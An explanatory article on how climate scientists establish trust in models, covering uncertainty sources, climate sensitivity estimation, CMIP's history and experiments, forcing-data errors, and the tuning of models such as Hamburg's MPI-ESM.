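# Model intercomparison, ensembles and IPCC assessment: how scientists establish trust in models they cannot test directly

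## Why models of complex systems cannot be checked in the ordinary way

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice using physical equations and approximations. Research centres maintain dozens of these models, and governments use the output to plan for floods, harvests and energy demand. In a model intercomparison, independent groups run the same experiments on their own models and publish the results in a common format. The collection of runs is called an ensemble. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses published research, including work on ensembles, in reports whose summaries governments approve line by line. Climate scientists rely on these comparisons and assessments to decide how far to trust projections that they cannot yet check against observations.

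Climate scientists need other ways to establish trust in their models because the usual check, comparing a forecast with what happened, comes too late. A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right, and after a few thousand forecasts knows a good deal about how reliable the model is. Someone who projects the climate of 2100 gets only one result, decades after people have made the decisions that depended on the projection.

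### What a climate model computes

The program divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes. For each box and each short time step, it solves equations for the motion of air and water on a rotating sphere and for the flow of heat, moisture and radiation. *Standardising the "Gregory method" for calculating equilibrium climate sensitivity* (Zehrung, King and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 models from the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6) and found grid spacings between 100 and 500 km. These grids are too coarse to represent a typical cumulus cloud, which is less than 1 km across, but modellers cannot leave clouds out because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat.

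Modellers get round this with parameterisation, which uses a simplified formula to calculate the average effect of the clouds in a box from quantities the model does have, such as temperature and humidity. These formulas contain numbers, such as the speed at which raindrops fall, that theory and measurement constrain only loosely. Modelling centres choose different formulas and numbers, which is partly why their models project different amounts of warming.

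A projection also needs an emissions path, which cannot be derived from physics, so the modeller picks a scenario and computes what would follow from it. Probably no scenario will match actual emissions exactly. In 2100 somebody could test an old model fairly by rerunning it with the emissions that really occurred, but the result would come too late to help anyone deciding now. Models can be tested against past climate, but Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate*, point out that long-term projections extrapolate to states with no counterpart in recent Earth history, so skill with the past does not guarantee skill with the future.

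### Where the spread comes from

Projections for the same year differ for largely unrelated reasons. Hawkins and Sutton (2009) split the spread into three parts, and Lehner, Deser and colleagues repeated the analysis with far more simulations in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020).

Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions. Climate scientists attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so an average across them is not a best estimate. Internal variability is fluctuation, such as El Niño, that the climate produces without any outside cause. If a modeller starts the same model twice from almost identical states, the weather in the two runs soon diverges, and improving the model will not prevent this. *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, by Deser, Lehner and colleagues,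 describes the resulting limits on accuracy as irreducible, especially for single regions and decades. Model uncertainty is the remainder. Two models given the same emissions warm by different amounts because their builders made different choices. Better science could in principle reduce this uncertainty, though progress has been slow.

Each kind of uncertainty calls for its own kind of ensemble.

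| Ensemble | What changes between runs | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Several scenarios, same set of models | The emissions path | Scenario uncertainty |
| One model run many times | The starting state | Internal variability |
| One model with varied parameters ("perturbed physics") | Uncertain numbers inside the parameterisations | Parameter uncertainty within one design |
| Many models ("multi-model") | The whole program | Model structure, mixed with parameter choices |

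When each model is run only once, the last row also includes internal variability, which has to be separated out. Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve to each model's temperature series and treated the curve as the response to emissions and the remaining fluctuations as internal variability. Lehner and colleagues checked this method using seven models, each run between 16 and 100 times. They measured internal variability from the variance among runs of the same model, and model uncertainty from the variance among the seven models' averages. Hawkins and Sutton's method worked well for global temperature, with a potential bias under 20%. For temperature in the British Isles or rainfall in the Sahel, the bias could reach 50%, because a natural swing over several decades looks much like a trend.

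The main source of uncertainty in a projection changes with the time horizon. For global temperature averaged over a decade, internal variability matters most at first, model uncertainty takes over for the first half of the century, and the choice of scenario dominates from about 2050. RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, explains that the scenario matters more later because next year's carbon dioxide level is much easier to predict than the level 50 years from now, after half a century of economic and technological change. Internal variability stays about the same size in degrees, so its share shrinks as the total uncertainty grows.

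None of the four ensembles captures the errors that all its models have in common. Sansom and colleagues call these errors model inadequacy, and call the differences between models model uncertainty. If every model omits the same process, the models can agree closely and still be wrong, and the risk is greater because modelling centres borrow components from one another. Sansom and colleagues allow for common errors by widening the ensemble's spread by a factor of one or more, where a factor of one treats the Earth as just another model. Because there are no data from the future, experts have to use their judgement to choose the factor for future climate.

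### Forcing, feedback and climate sensitivity

Much of the disagreement between models comes down to one number, and a single line of algebra is enough to see why. Let N be the net energy flowing into the planet at the top of the atmosphere, in watts per square metre. In a steady climate N is zero. A forcing F is a change imposed on that balance, for example by added carbon dioxide. As the planet warms by T degrees it sends more energy back to space, and the feedback parameter λ gives the change in N for each degree of warming:

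N = F + λT

λ is negative, because a warmer planet loses more heat. Individual feedbacks are responses to warming that make it more or less so: melting ice exposes dark ocean and strengthens the warming, while changes in cloud can push either way.

If a doubling of carbon dioxide gives F = 3.9 W/m² and λ is −1.3 W/m² per degree, the planet at first gains 3.9 W/m², when T is zero. The gain falls to 2.6 W/m² after one degree of warming and 1.3 after two, and at 3.0 °C it reaches zero and the warming stops. This eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is called the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). In this simple picture, it equals F divided by the size of λ.

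Halving the size of λ, to −0.65, with the same forcing gives a warming of 6.0 °C. Because the forcing is divided by the size of λ, equal errors in λ have unequal effects on ECS. If the true size of λ is 0.4 above 1.3, ECS is 2.3 °C; if it is 0.4 below, ECS is 4.3 °C. A modest error in a cloud formula can therefore change ECS substantially, and by more upward than downward. The IPCC's sixth assessment report weighed several kinds of evidence, not models alone, and put the best estimate of ECS at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

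ECS describes warming that the planet would take many centuries to reach, so the transient climate response (TCR) is more useful for the coming decades. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2* defines TCR as the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled, after about 70 years, in an experiment where its concentration rises by 1% a year. TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point. If the planet in the example above is still gaining 1.3 W/m² in year 70, the equation gives a warming of 2.0 °C, with another degree to come.

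### Estimating ECS from a short run

Measuring a model's own ECS directly means doubling the carbon dioxide and waiting for the temperature to settle. In a model with a full ocean, this takes millennia of simulated time, and few centres can spare the computing. *A new method for diagnosing radiative forcing and climate sensitivity* (Gregory, Ingram and colleagues, 2004) introduced a shortcut that modellers still use. Gregory and colleagues quadrupled carbon dioxide instantly and plotted each year's N against that year's T. If the equation above holds with a constant λ, the points fall on a straight line. The line has slope λ and meets the vertical axis at F. The value of T where it crosses N = 0 is the final warming, and halving this gives the figure for a doubling. Gregory and colleagues used 90 years of simulation, but the standard is now 150.

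They first tried the regression on a model with a "slab" ocean, a motionless layer 50 m deep that settles within about 20 years. It gave 3.8 °C, close to the 3.6 °C from the settled run. With a full ocean, the points no longer followed a straight line. The first 90 years of HadCM3, a British model, implied an ECS of about 3 °C. In a run of more than 1,000 years, the slope flattened as the deep ocean warmed, and extending the line through the later points to N = 0 gave about 5 °C, which Gregory and colleagues regarded as a lower limit.

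HadCM3 was an extreme case of a general tendency. Rugenstein, Bloch-Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Equilibrium climate sensitivity estimated by equilibrating climate models*, collected 27 very long simulations from 15 models and found a median equilibrium warming 17% larger than the estimate from the first 150 years. As the pattern of warming shifts, the feedbacks in most regions do less to stabilise the climate, so λ is not really constant. *Multivariate Estimations of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity from Short Transient Warming Simulations* (2020) addresses this by adding the planet's reflectivity and its efficiency at radiating heat to the regression, and tests the result against a run of 5,900 years. *High-resolution (1 km) Köppen-Geiger maps for 1901–2099 based on constrained CMIP6 projections* uses a cruder remedy, dropping the first 20 years, which gives estimates that are slightly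 higher and closer to those from long runs.

The estimate also relies on smaller approximations. Halving the result assumes that quadrupling carbon dioxide exerts exactly twice the forcing of doubling it, which is not quite true. Zehrung and colleagues also identified 32 ways to process the same data before and during the regression. The choice barely affected the results across the 44 models, with the median staying near 3.9 °C and the range near 1.8 to 5.7 °C. But a different line-fitting method lowered one model's estimate by 24%.

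Published values of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) for models are therefore estimates, mostly on the low side, of how much each model would warm after a doubling of CO2 if it were run for long enough. They do not show whether the Earth would warm by the same amount.

### Verification, confirmation and adequacy for purpose

The classic statement of this difficulty came from earth scientists and philosophers concerned about nuclear waste. In the early 1990s, US agencies wanted assurance that computer models of groundwater could support the case for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and papers increasingly described models as "verified" and "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that such models cannot be verified.

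Verifying something means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct. A piece of mathematics inside the program may be such a system, but a model of an aquifer or a climate never is, because its inputs are incomplete, processes smaller than the grid are lost, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions. When such a model fails to match the data, something in it is wrong, but the modeller may not be able to tell what. A match can be more misleading, because different models can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel so that a faulty model looks right. Inferring that a model is true because it matches the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If somebody promises to stay at home and write whenever it rains, finding them at their desk does not show that it is raining.

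Oreskes and colleagues were equally critical of a common safeguard, tuning the model on half the data and testing it on the other half. They observed that the model usually does badly on the second half, so the modeller adjusts it again and that half is used for tuning too. They also pointed to five groundwater models that researchers had revisited years later. None had predicted the future accurately, either because the modellers had misconceived the system or because conditions had changed in ways they had not foreseen. Scientists can only confirm such models by degrees, and confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful comparisons.

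The argument that models cannot be verified is logically sound, but it doesn't help distinguish a good climate model from a bad one, because it applies equally to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues themselves say. The failures of the five groundwater models are more informative, although several of those models had been fitted to short records, and five groundwater models are weak evidence about climate models.

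The philosopher Wendy Parker offers a more usable standard, which is to test whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, given who will use it, by what method and in what circumstances. Parker thinks that even "confirming the model" is the wrong aim, since modellers know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false. A slab-ocean model is useless for learning how ocean currents will change, but it may still be adequate for a quick estimate of climate sensitivity. On this view, errors that cancel each other need not disqualify a model if they cancel reliably in the intended use. For a projection, they must continue to cancel in a climate nobody has seen. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists discounted or excluded some CMIP6 models when they estimated future warming, but kept them for some other variables.

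Judging models by their adequacy for purpose does not make the evidence any easier to get. Forecasters can test a storm-surge model directly against a series of real storms, but scientists can test a model's projections for 2100 only indirectly, by looking at its design and its performance in other settings. It is often hard to say how much this evidence should count. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists limited observations and the opacity of models among the persistent obstacles to evaluation. The philosopher Joel Katzav has objected that we will rarely know whether climate models are adequate for prediction within a stated margin, and would ask only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is also a purpose, and that it is easier to show a model is adequate for it. That seems right, but it concedes a good deal, because a planner deciding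 the height of a sea wall usually wants more than a possibility.

Judging a model by its purpose also requires someone to set that purpose. The Yucca Mountain analysts had already proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues objected that this assumes the regulations are adequate. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) describes a related problem in microbiome research, where adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluation when one group produces the data and another uses them. Similarly, modelling centres often produce climate projections for planners whom the modellers never meet.

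The same difficulty arises in proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which would use a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world, to prove that the system is safe. The proof belongs to a closed system and a computer can check it, but the world model describes an open system, and nobody can fully test how well it fits the situations that matter most before relying on it.

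## Setting a common experiment: the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project

Climate modellers can find out where their models disagree, and why, only if all the models have run the same experiment. For a long time, the models had no common experiment. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, describes how each group used to analyse its own model, alone or with close collaborators. A group that joins an intercomparison must follow a set design and let outsiders examine the output.

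### From AMIP to CMIP6

Early comparisons found large differences between models. In the 1980s one project compared radiation codes, the parts of a model that calculate how heat and sunlight pass through the air. Even for heat radiation under a cloudless sky, the codes disagreed by 30 to 70 W/m², whereas doubling carbon dioxide changes the energy balance by only about 4 W/m². Another project, FANGIO, imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmospheric models. Because every model had the same warming, differences in the energy balance had to come from feedbacks, and the organisers concluded that clouds were the main reason the models disagreed about climate sensitivity.

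The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) made such comparisons systematic in 1990. Participants simulated the years 1979 to 1988 using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, with the same carbon dioxide level and solar brightness, and returned their results in a standard format. The US Department of Energy provided computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. For many groups, this was the first chance to run a model for more than one simulated year. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, count 31 participating groups by 1995, almost the entire field.

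AMIP could not simulate climate change because its organisers had fixed the temperature of the sea in advance. Doing so requires a coupled model, which computes ocean and atmosphere together. CMIP's official history dates the coupled project to 1995. The first phase, CMIP1, compared simulations of an unchanging present-day climate. CMIP2, from 1997, added the experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. Both phases collected little data, mostly long-term averages, with monthly values for only a few quantities such as surface temperature and rainfall. CMIP2+ requested much more, including daily data, but this took so much extra work that it received only 12 complete sets of output.

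CMIP3, which the modelling centres endorsed in 2003, addressed two other problems. First, the IPCC had approved a new set of emissions scenarios only a year before its 2001 report, so most groups had managed to run just two of them. CMIP3 therefore included scenarios in its own twelve experiments, along with the first common simulation of the twentieth century, which researchers could compare with observations. Second, only a few groups had been able to analyse the earlier data. CMIP3 made more than 30 terabytes of data available to any student or researcher.

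The open data attracted new users, who made their own requests. CMIP5 (the organisers skipped CMIP4 to match the numbering of the IPCC's reports) tried to serve researchers in climate impacts, economics and biogeochemistry as well as climate modellers. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues report that CMIP5 took so much computing and staff time that it blocked other research at the modelling centres. CMIP6's organisers wanted to loosen the tie to the IPCC and return to scientific questions. They kept a small compulsory core and moved everything else, including scenarios, into voluntary projects.

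### What each compulsory experiment isolates

CMIP's core experiments are called the DECK, for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate. A centre must complete them to take part. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version.

| Experiment | What the modellers do | What it isolates |
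|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial control | Hold all forcings at roughly 1850 levels for several centuries | Internal variability, and drift in the model itself |
| Historical | Apply the estimated forcings of 1850 to 2021 | The response to the real mixture of causes |
| AMIP | Run the atmosphere over observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice | Errors that arise without the ocean model |
| 1% a year | Raise carbon dioxide for 140 years, to four times its starting level | The gradual response, including TCR at year 70 |
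| Abrupt quadrupling | Multiply carbon dioxide by four at once | Feedbacks and ECS |
| Fixed sea surface (three runs) | Hold the sea at the model's own pre-industrial temperatures | The forcing that the model itself produces |

Modellers start the historical and carbon dioxide runs from a point in the control run. Subtracting the control leaves the effect of whatever they changed, plus internal variability. This fails if the control is itself warming or cooling, which can happen because a model's deep ocean may take millennia to settle. CMIP has no rules on how a centre should bring its model into balance, but Dunne and colleagues now ask for at least 100 years of the control run before the other runs branch off, so that users can measure the drift. The largest ocean drift they report from CMIP6 was about 0.06 °C a century.

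The AMIP run helps to locate faults. If a coupled model produces too little monsoon rain, but its atmosphere model produces the right amount when given observed sea surface temperatures, the ocean model is the first place to look for the error. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) uses the same design to compare weather and climate models built with machine learning.

The fixed-sea-surface runs estimate the forcing F in the equation N = F + λT. Because the sea cannot warm, the temperature change T stays close to zero and the energy imbalance N is approximately F. Modellers need this number because models with different forcings and feedbacks can produce the same final warming. A model with a forcing of 3.9 W/m² and a feedback parameter λ of −1.3 warms by 3.0 °C, and so does a model with 3.3 and −1.1. Their results could diverge when something other than carbon dioxide changes.

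These runs, which were only "strongly encouraged" in CMIP6, are the only new requirement in CMIP7. The historical run has moved into the DECK, but it was already compulsory. Dunne and colleagues also recommend, but do not require, that centres extend the quadrupling run from 150 years to 300. Estimates of ECS from the first 150 years tend to be too low, and another 150 should capture part of the missing warming, though the ocean will still be far from equilibrium.

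CMIP7 also encourages centres to drive their models with carbon dioxide emissions and have each model calculate how much stays in the air. In most earlier runs, modellers prescribed the concentration. The new runs are more relevant to governments, which set policy in terms of emissions, but they are harder to compare. In CMIP6, the emissions-driven models simulated carbon dioxide concentrations for 2014 that ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high, so two models could warm differently because their forests and oceans had absorbed different amounts. Every model still uses prescribed concentrations in the 1% and quadrupling runs, so that scientists can compare how the models respond to the same amount of carbon dioxide.

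### Shared inputs and shared mistakes

The historical run needs a record of everything outside the climate system that has influenced it since 1850. CMIP supplies this record as forcing datasets, including greenhouse gases, air pollution, volcanic eruptions, sunlight, ozone and land use. Project leaders Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) say in *Guest post* that using the same inputs makes results easier to compare.

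Suppose one model warms by 0.3 °C more than another over the historical period. If the two groups had used different estimates of sulphur pollution, which cools the planet, nobody could tell whether the gap came from those estimates or from the models. If both groups had used the same estimates, the gap would have to come from the models or from internal variability, which scientists can measure by running each model repeatedly.

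Giving models the same file does not guarantee the same forcing in W/m², because each model calculates for itself how a given amount of gas changes the energy balance. At a 2026 CMIP conference in Kyoto, Shiv Priyam Raghuraman of the University of Illinois said that about half the spread in models' effective forcing comes from how they calculate the instantaneous effect, before clouds or anything else has adjusted. Physicists know that effect much more precisely than the models' disagreement would suggest. So, four decades after the first comparison of radiation codes, some of the spread in the ensemble still comes from poor approximations in the models' radiation schemes. Modellers ought to be able to remove that part of the spread.

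A drawback of common inputs is that the spread between models does not reflect uncertainty about those inputs. Dunne and colleagues ended the historical period in 2021 because estimates of short-lived pollutants become less certain after that. Earlier estimates are uncertain too, but that uncertainty does not appear in the spread if every model uses the same pollution data.

In February 2026 the project's office reported an error in the historical ozone data (CMIP IPO, *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups*, 2026). The ozone files for the control and historical runs did not join up. The corrected version had about 10% more ozone over the historical period, mainly because of a vertical shift in the stratosphere. CMIP's leaders advised centres that take ozone as an input to repeat their control, historical and AMIP runs if they could. Four days later, they changed their advice about which ozone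 file to use for the control run.

There were other mistakes in the same months. One release of the emissions files for two future scenarios gave no emissions from burning vegetation. An error in the nitrogen data was minor enough that centres did not need to repeat anything. PCMDI's *input4MIPs source id CMIP7*, a public list of dataset versions, records a mapping bug in the pollution figures for 2022 and 2023, after the historical run ends.

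Comparing models would have been a poor way to find the ozone error, because every model that read the file had the same fault. Models that calculate their own ozone offer a partial check, but they also differ from the others in many other ways. A mismatch between two files revealed this error, and an error without a visible jump could go unnoticed for much longer. The project is open about mistakes and publishes version numbers, known faults and advice on what to rerun. The CMIP office also asked any centre that had run both ozone versions to share the results, which would let scientists measure how much the error mattered.

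### The archive

The organisers learned from CMIP2+ that outsiders could make little use of the experiments if each centre stored its results in its own way, so since CMIP3 they have specified file formats, variable names and units. Centres publish their results through the Earth System Grid Federation, an international system for sharing model output. For CMIP7, the list of requested data starts from 132 basic variables, and 106 authors from 25 countries helped work out what else to include.

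Descriptions of the models have been less orderly, and users complained to CMIP that they had to piece them together from journal articles, websites and technical documents. A centre must now submit a standard description of its model's components and grids, which reviewers check before the centre can publish any data. Files must also pass an automatic format test, or CMIP may remove them from the search index. These checks catch mislabelled files, but they do not test whether the simulated climate is realistic. CMIP has a separate tool, the Rapid Evaluation Framework, for comparing output with observations.

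Open data led many more people to examine the models, but Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that it has also widened the gap between the people who build models and those who use the output. Many users treat the models as black boxes, and their analyses rarely help developers fix problems. The researchers also think CMIP has drawn effort towards the largest and most complicated models at the expense of simpler ones. The new documentation may help users understand the models, but it doesn't address the neglect of simpler ones, since the DECK itself requires a full coupled model.

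### The burden of CMIP6 and the Fast Track

CMIP6 eventually endorsed 22 specialised projects, on subjects from clouds to geoengineering. Each had a scientific case, but together they made demands on the same modelling centres at the same time. Dunne and colleagues write that efforts to combine the projects' requirements into one request made them look like a single enormous demand. The centres added to the pressure because they were eager to finish everything in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment, and the attempt to detach CMIP from the IPCC's calendar largely failed.

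CMIP7 no longer endorses whole projects. There are now 40 specialised projects, which set their own timetables and can use CMIP's data standards and forcing files. CMIP has picked a short list of their experiments, called the Assessment Fast Track, for the next IPCC assessment. According to CMIP, a task team proposed a first version in September 2023, consulted the modelling centres and the wider community twice, and settled the list in March 2024. The list includes new emissions scenarios, short-term predictions, and runs with only greenhouse gases, only aerosols or only natural causes, which scientists use to work out how much each has contributed to past warming.

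Every experiment on the list is optional, but a centre that wants its model to count in the IPCC report has good reason to run them on time. Scimex's *Australia's climate future*, which announces a new Australian model, mentions the Fast Track's "strict deadlines" and the better chance of inclusion in the report. The list is far shorter than CMIP6's, which eases the burden on centres, but the IPCC still largely determines when they must work hardest.

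### CMIP7 in late 2026

CMIP7 is running late, mostly because each step has to wait for the one before. The CMIP office released the full set of historical forcing data in October 2025. It had promised inputs by January 2026 for the first two scenarios, the highest-emission one and a very low one, but did not have them complete until April. The archive was due to accept CMIP7 data by February but opened in June. In a November 2025 survey, about 14 centres said they intended to deliver their control, historical and first scenario runs by 1 July 2026. Groups that model regional climate, ice sheets and impacts on people were waiting for those runs before starting their own work.

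More than 30 centres expect to contribute over five million gigabytes of data in total, according to Dingley and colleagues. On 1 September, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, described modelling groups as "just getting started" on the full simulations. Some results existed by November, when *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar by the European high-resolution modelling project EERIE, presented findings from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit, including data from a Met Office model.

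The delay leaves little time for analysis. CLIVAR, an international programme on climate variability, has organised a workshop for 6 to 8 January 2027 to compare whatever simulations are available by then with the historical record. It gives the IPCC's deadline for papers as 15 March, about nine weeks later. Governments have yet to agree when the IPCC's reports will appear, so the deadline could still change. If it does not, the first papers on CMIP7 will probably cover only some of the models, and the centres that submit early will influence the assessment more than the quality of their models alone would justify.

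### Research project or public service

Modelling centres pay for CMIP's computing and data preparation, while much of the academic credit goes to researchers who download the output and publish on it. CMIP requires data users to cite and acknowledge the contributors, partly to help the contributors secure funding. CMIP has had a permanent office with full-time staff since 2020, but Dunne and colleagues say the modelling centres, the archive and the people who compile the forcing data still have no structural funding. All of them depend on national research grants with differing priorities.

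Research grants are better suited to developing new models than to supplying projections regularly. A new phase of CMIP begins every six or seven years. The historical runs in CMIP6 stopped at 2014, so anyone comparing those models with more recent weather has had to rely on a scenario's assumptions about emissions. Planners would want projections that arrive on a known date, use recent data and come from a stable, well-documented model, but researchers want to change the model and earn little credit for running the old one again.

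Dunne and colleagues cite papers by the climate scientists Gavin Schmidt, Christian Jakob and Bjorn Stevens to support the view that running the models in a more sustained way might serve assessments and planners better. In weather forecasting, national services have long run the daily forecasts while researchers work on better methods. On this view, a similar division in climate modelling could free scientists from spending years on routine runs, and users would no longer have to wait for a research project to finish.

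Dunne and colleagues do not dispute the aim but say that no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the models and infrastructure to do this. They also credit the present funding with keeping the research at a high standard. A further risk is that an operational service with a fixed budget might run only three or four models, even if it ran them very well. Comparing models is informative only if there are enough of them, built differently enough, for their results to differ. The service would therefore still need a research ensemble alongside it to show how much its few models might be missing.

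The forcing data look like the easiest part to hand over. Compiling them is regular work, every centre depends on them, and the ozone episode showed how much trouble a late correction can cause. According to Dunne and colleagues, CMIP held a workshop in October 2024 on delivering the data regularly. Dingley and colleagues say that CMIP plans to extend the historical files to 2025, and perhaps further, during CMIP7.

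## Tuning a model and disclosing how it was done

Before a centre runs any of CMIP's experiments, its modellers tune the model by adjusting uncertain numbers in its parameterisations until the output matches chosen observations. Anyone who judges the model later needs to know how they tuned it, because agreement with an observation is weaker evidence if they adjusted the model to produce it.

### Why an untuned model drifts

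A new model run with pre-industrial carbon dioxide might absorb 2 W/m² more sunlight than it loses as heat. It would then warm, without any external forcing, until the extra heat loss closed the gap. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) estimate that each W/m² causes 0.5 to 1.5 °C of warming, so this model would settle 1 to 3 °C too warm. Clouds cool the planet by a net 20 W/m² or so, and a 5% error in that figure would upset the balance by 1 W/m². Observations of the cloud effect are uncertain by several W/m².

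Early coupled models were so far out of balance that modellers added or removed heat and fresh water artificially, a practice called flux correction. A tuning paper excerpted in the blog post *models on and off the catwalk* (2014) explains that most centres now control the balance by adjusting clouds instead. They often adjust the speed at which ice crystals fall. Crystals that fall faster leave less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. The modeller looks for a speed at which the two nearly cancel.

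A model's energy budget can appear balanced because errors in its parts cancel out. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* reports that the default version of ICON, a German model, reached a reasonable balance only because its absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat were both too large. The researchers had to adjust 13 parameters by hand to get a fair baseline for their own work.

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters. When asked which targets were decisive, 70% named the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere and 26% named global temperature. Centres most often adjusted clouds and convection, followed by the reflectivity of snow and sea ice and ocean mixing.

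### The usual order of work

Modellers usually begin with single processes. They run one column of the atmosphere model and compare its clouds with those in a much more detailed simulation of the same weather. Next they tune whole components, such as the atmosphere over observed sea surface temperatures, as in AMIP. Finally, they couple the atmosphere and ocean and check the energy balance of the coupled model. In the survey, 44% of centres used single-column models, 83% tuned the atmosphere and land with prescribed sea surface temperatures, and 74% adjusted the coupled model under pre-industrial conditions.

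This order saves computing time, because the atmosphere alone settles within a few simulated years. But a well-tuned atmosphere can still drift once the ocean responds to its errors. *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) describes how American groups handle this drift. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), for example, retunes its coupled model if the remaining imbalance exceeds 0.1 to 0.2 W/m², usually with small changes to clouds.

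Tuning can correct only some of a model's errors. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the CMIP5 models' pre-industrial temperatures ranged from 12.0 to 14.8 °C, although the real figure is uncertain by only about half a degree. Many models also produce a false second band of tropical rain that no amount of tuning has removed. Improving one feature often makes another worse, so modellers have to decide which features matter most to them. For example, Australian modellers changed a British atmosphere model to reduce errors in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere, which may have made it less accurate in other regions.

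### Tuning down a sensitivity of 7 °C

The most fully documented case comes from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Its CMIP5 model had an ECS of about 3.5 °C. The developers later found programming errors that affected cloud cover and energy conservation. After they corrected these in late 2013, ECS doubled to about 7 °C, because low tropical clouds now vanished rapidly as the model warmed. *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes what the team did next.

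The old model already warmed more than observed over the twentieth century, and one twice as sensitive would do worse. The developers would not put the errors back, and they had no plans at the time to add more cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, so they decided to lower the sensitivity, aiming for 3 °C. When this proved difficult, they discussed 4 °C as an upper limit. They chose the target from experience rather than calculating it from the temperature record.

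To tune sensitivity they had to measure it often. The standard regression needs a coupled model that has already settled, which takes weeks or months of computing. The team instead ran the atmosphere alone, once over observed sea surface temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer everywhere. Ten simulated years of each were more than enough, and both runs finished overnight. The difference between their energy balances gives an estimate of the feedback parameter λ. This is not quite the λ of the coupled model, partly because the sea ice cannot melt, so the team used the previous model, whose ECS they knew, as a yardstick:

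new ECS ≈ old ECS × (old λ / new λ)

The corrected model's λ was about half that of the old one, so doubling 3.5 °C gives an estimate of 7 °C. This shortcut assumes that the forcing from carbon dioxide has not changed and that the ratio of the two λs would be the same in coupled models. When the team tested it on an intermediate version, the estimate of nearly 5 °C was close to the 4.8 °C from a full coupled run.

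The most effective control was the rate at which rising shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. With little mixing, rising air rained out efficiently and left the layer between about 1 and 3 km dry. Nearly all the model's low cloud therefore lay below that layer, where warming dried the air and removed the cloud. When the team tried a mixing rate ten times higher, more cloud formed in the 1 to 3 km layer, and gains there could offset losses below.

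Sensitivity gradually rose again to nearly 5 °C as development continued. The team traced the parameters responsible, but the next version had sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land, and the settings that corrected these faults tended to raise sensitivity. A change that helped low cloud form under a layer of warmer air finally made a compromise possible. The finished model had an ECS of about 2.8 °C. On average, 100 historical runs of one version and 10 of another matched the observed warming very closely.

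That agreement shows that the tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that the model's sensitivity is right, because the developers set the sensitivity to produce the agreement. The value of 2.8 °C also does not independently support an ECS near 3 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner did not constrain the individual cloud feedbacks, so the total may be good even if some of them are wrong. Scientists can still test the model against observations not used in the tuning, such as evidence of the climate during the last ice age.

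The case also suggests that other centres may have dropped very sensitive models without telling anyone. If development choices varied at random, Mauritsen and Roeckner would expect more highly sensitive models than CMIP3 and CMIP5 contained. They stress that other explanations, including chance, are possible, and that they cannot tell how common the practice is.

### What centres say they do

In the 2014 survey, 35% of centres rated past warming a very important or decisive target, and 30% said they would not consider it at all during development. The respondents were groups attending a meeting about tuning, so they may not be typical.

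Schmidt and colleagues give details showing that the six US centres differed too. The table describes models from around the time of CMIP5, except for the Department of Energy's, which was still in development.

| Centre | Use of past warming | Treatment of aerosol cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Present-day run must be warmer than the pre-industrial one | Adjusted |
| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) | Not a target | Not adjusted alone, but ratio of total forcing to sensitivity kept near the previous model's |
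| NASA Goddard Institute (GISS) | Not a target | Preset in the simpler versions, calculated freely in others |
| NCAR | "Reasonable" trend required, without fine-tuning | Kept weaker than about 1.5 W/m² |
| NASA's and NOAA's forecasting centres | Not a target | Not adjusted |

None of the six tuned directly to the temperature trend or to a chosen sensitivity. When the paper appeared, Gavin Schmidt wrote on Twitter that "climate models don't tune to 20th Century temperature trends", a remark the paper's editor quotes in the blog post *practice and philosophy of climate* (2017). That was not true of all models. The Hamburg team had already tuned to such trends, and Mauritsen and Roeckner report that GFDL has also considered the temperature record when tuning both aerosol forcing and sensitivity.

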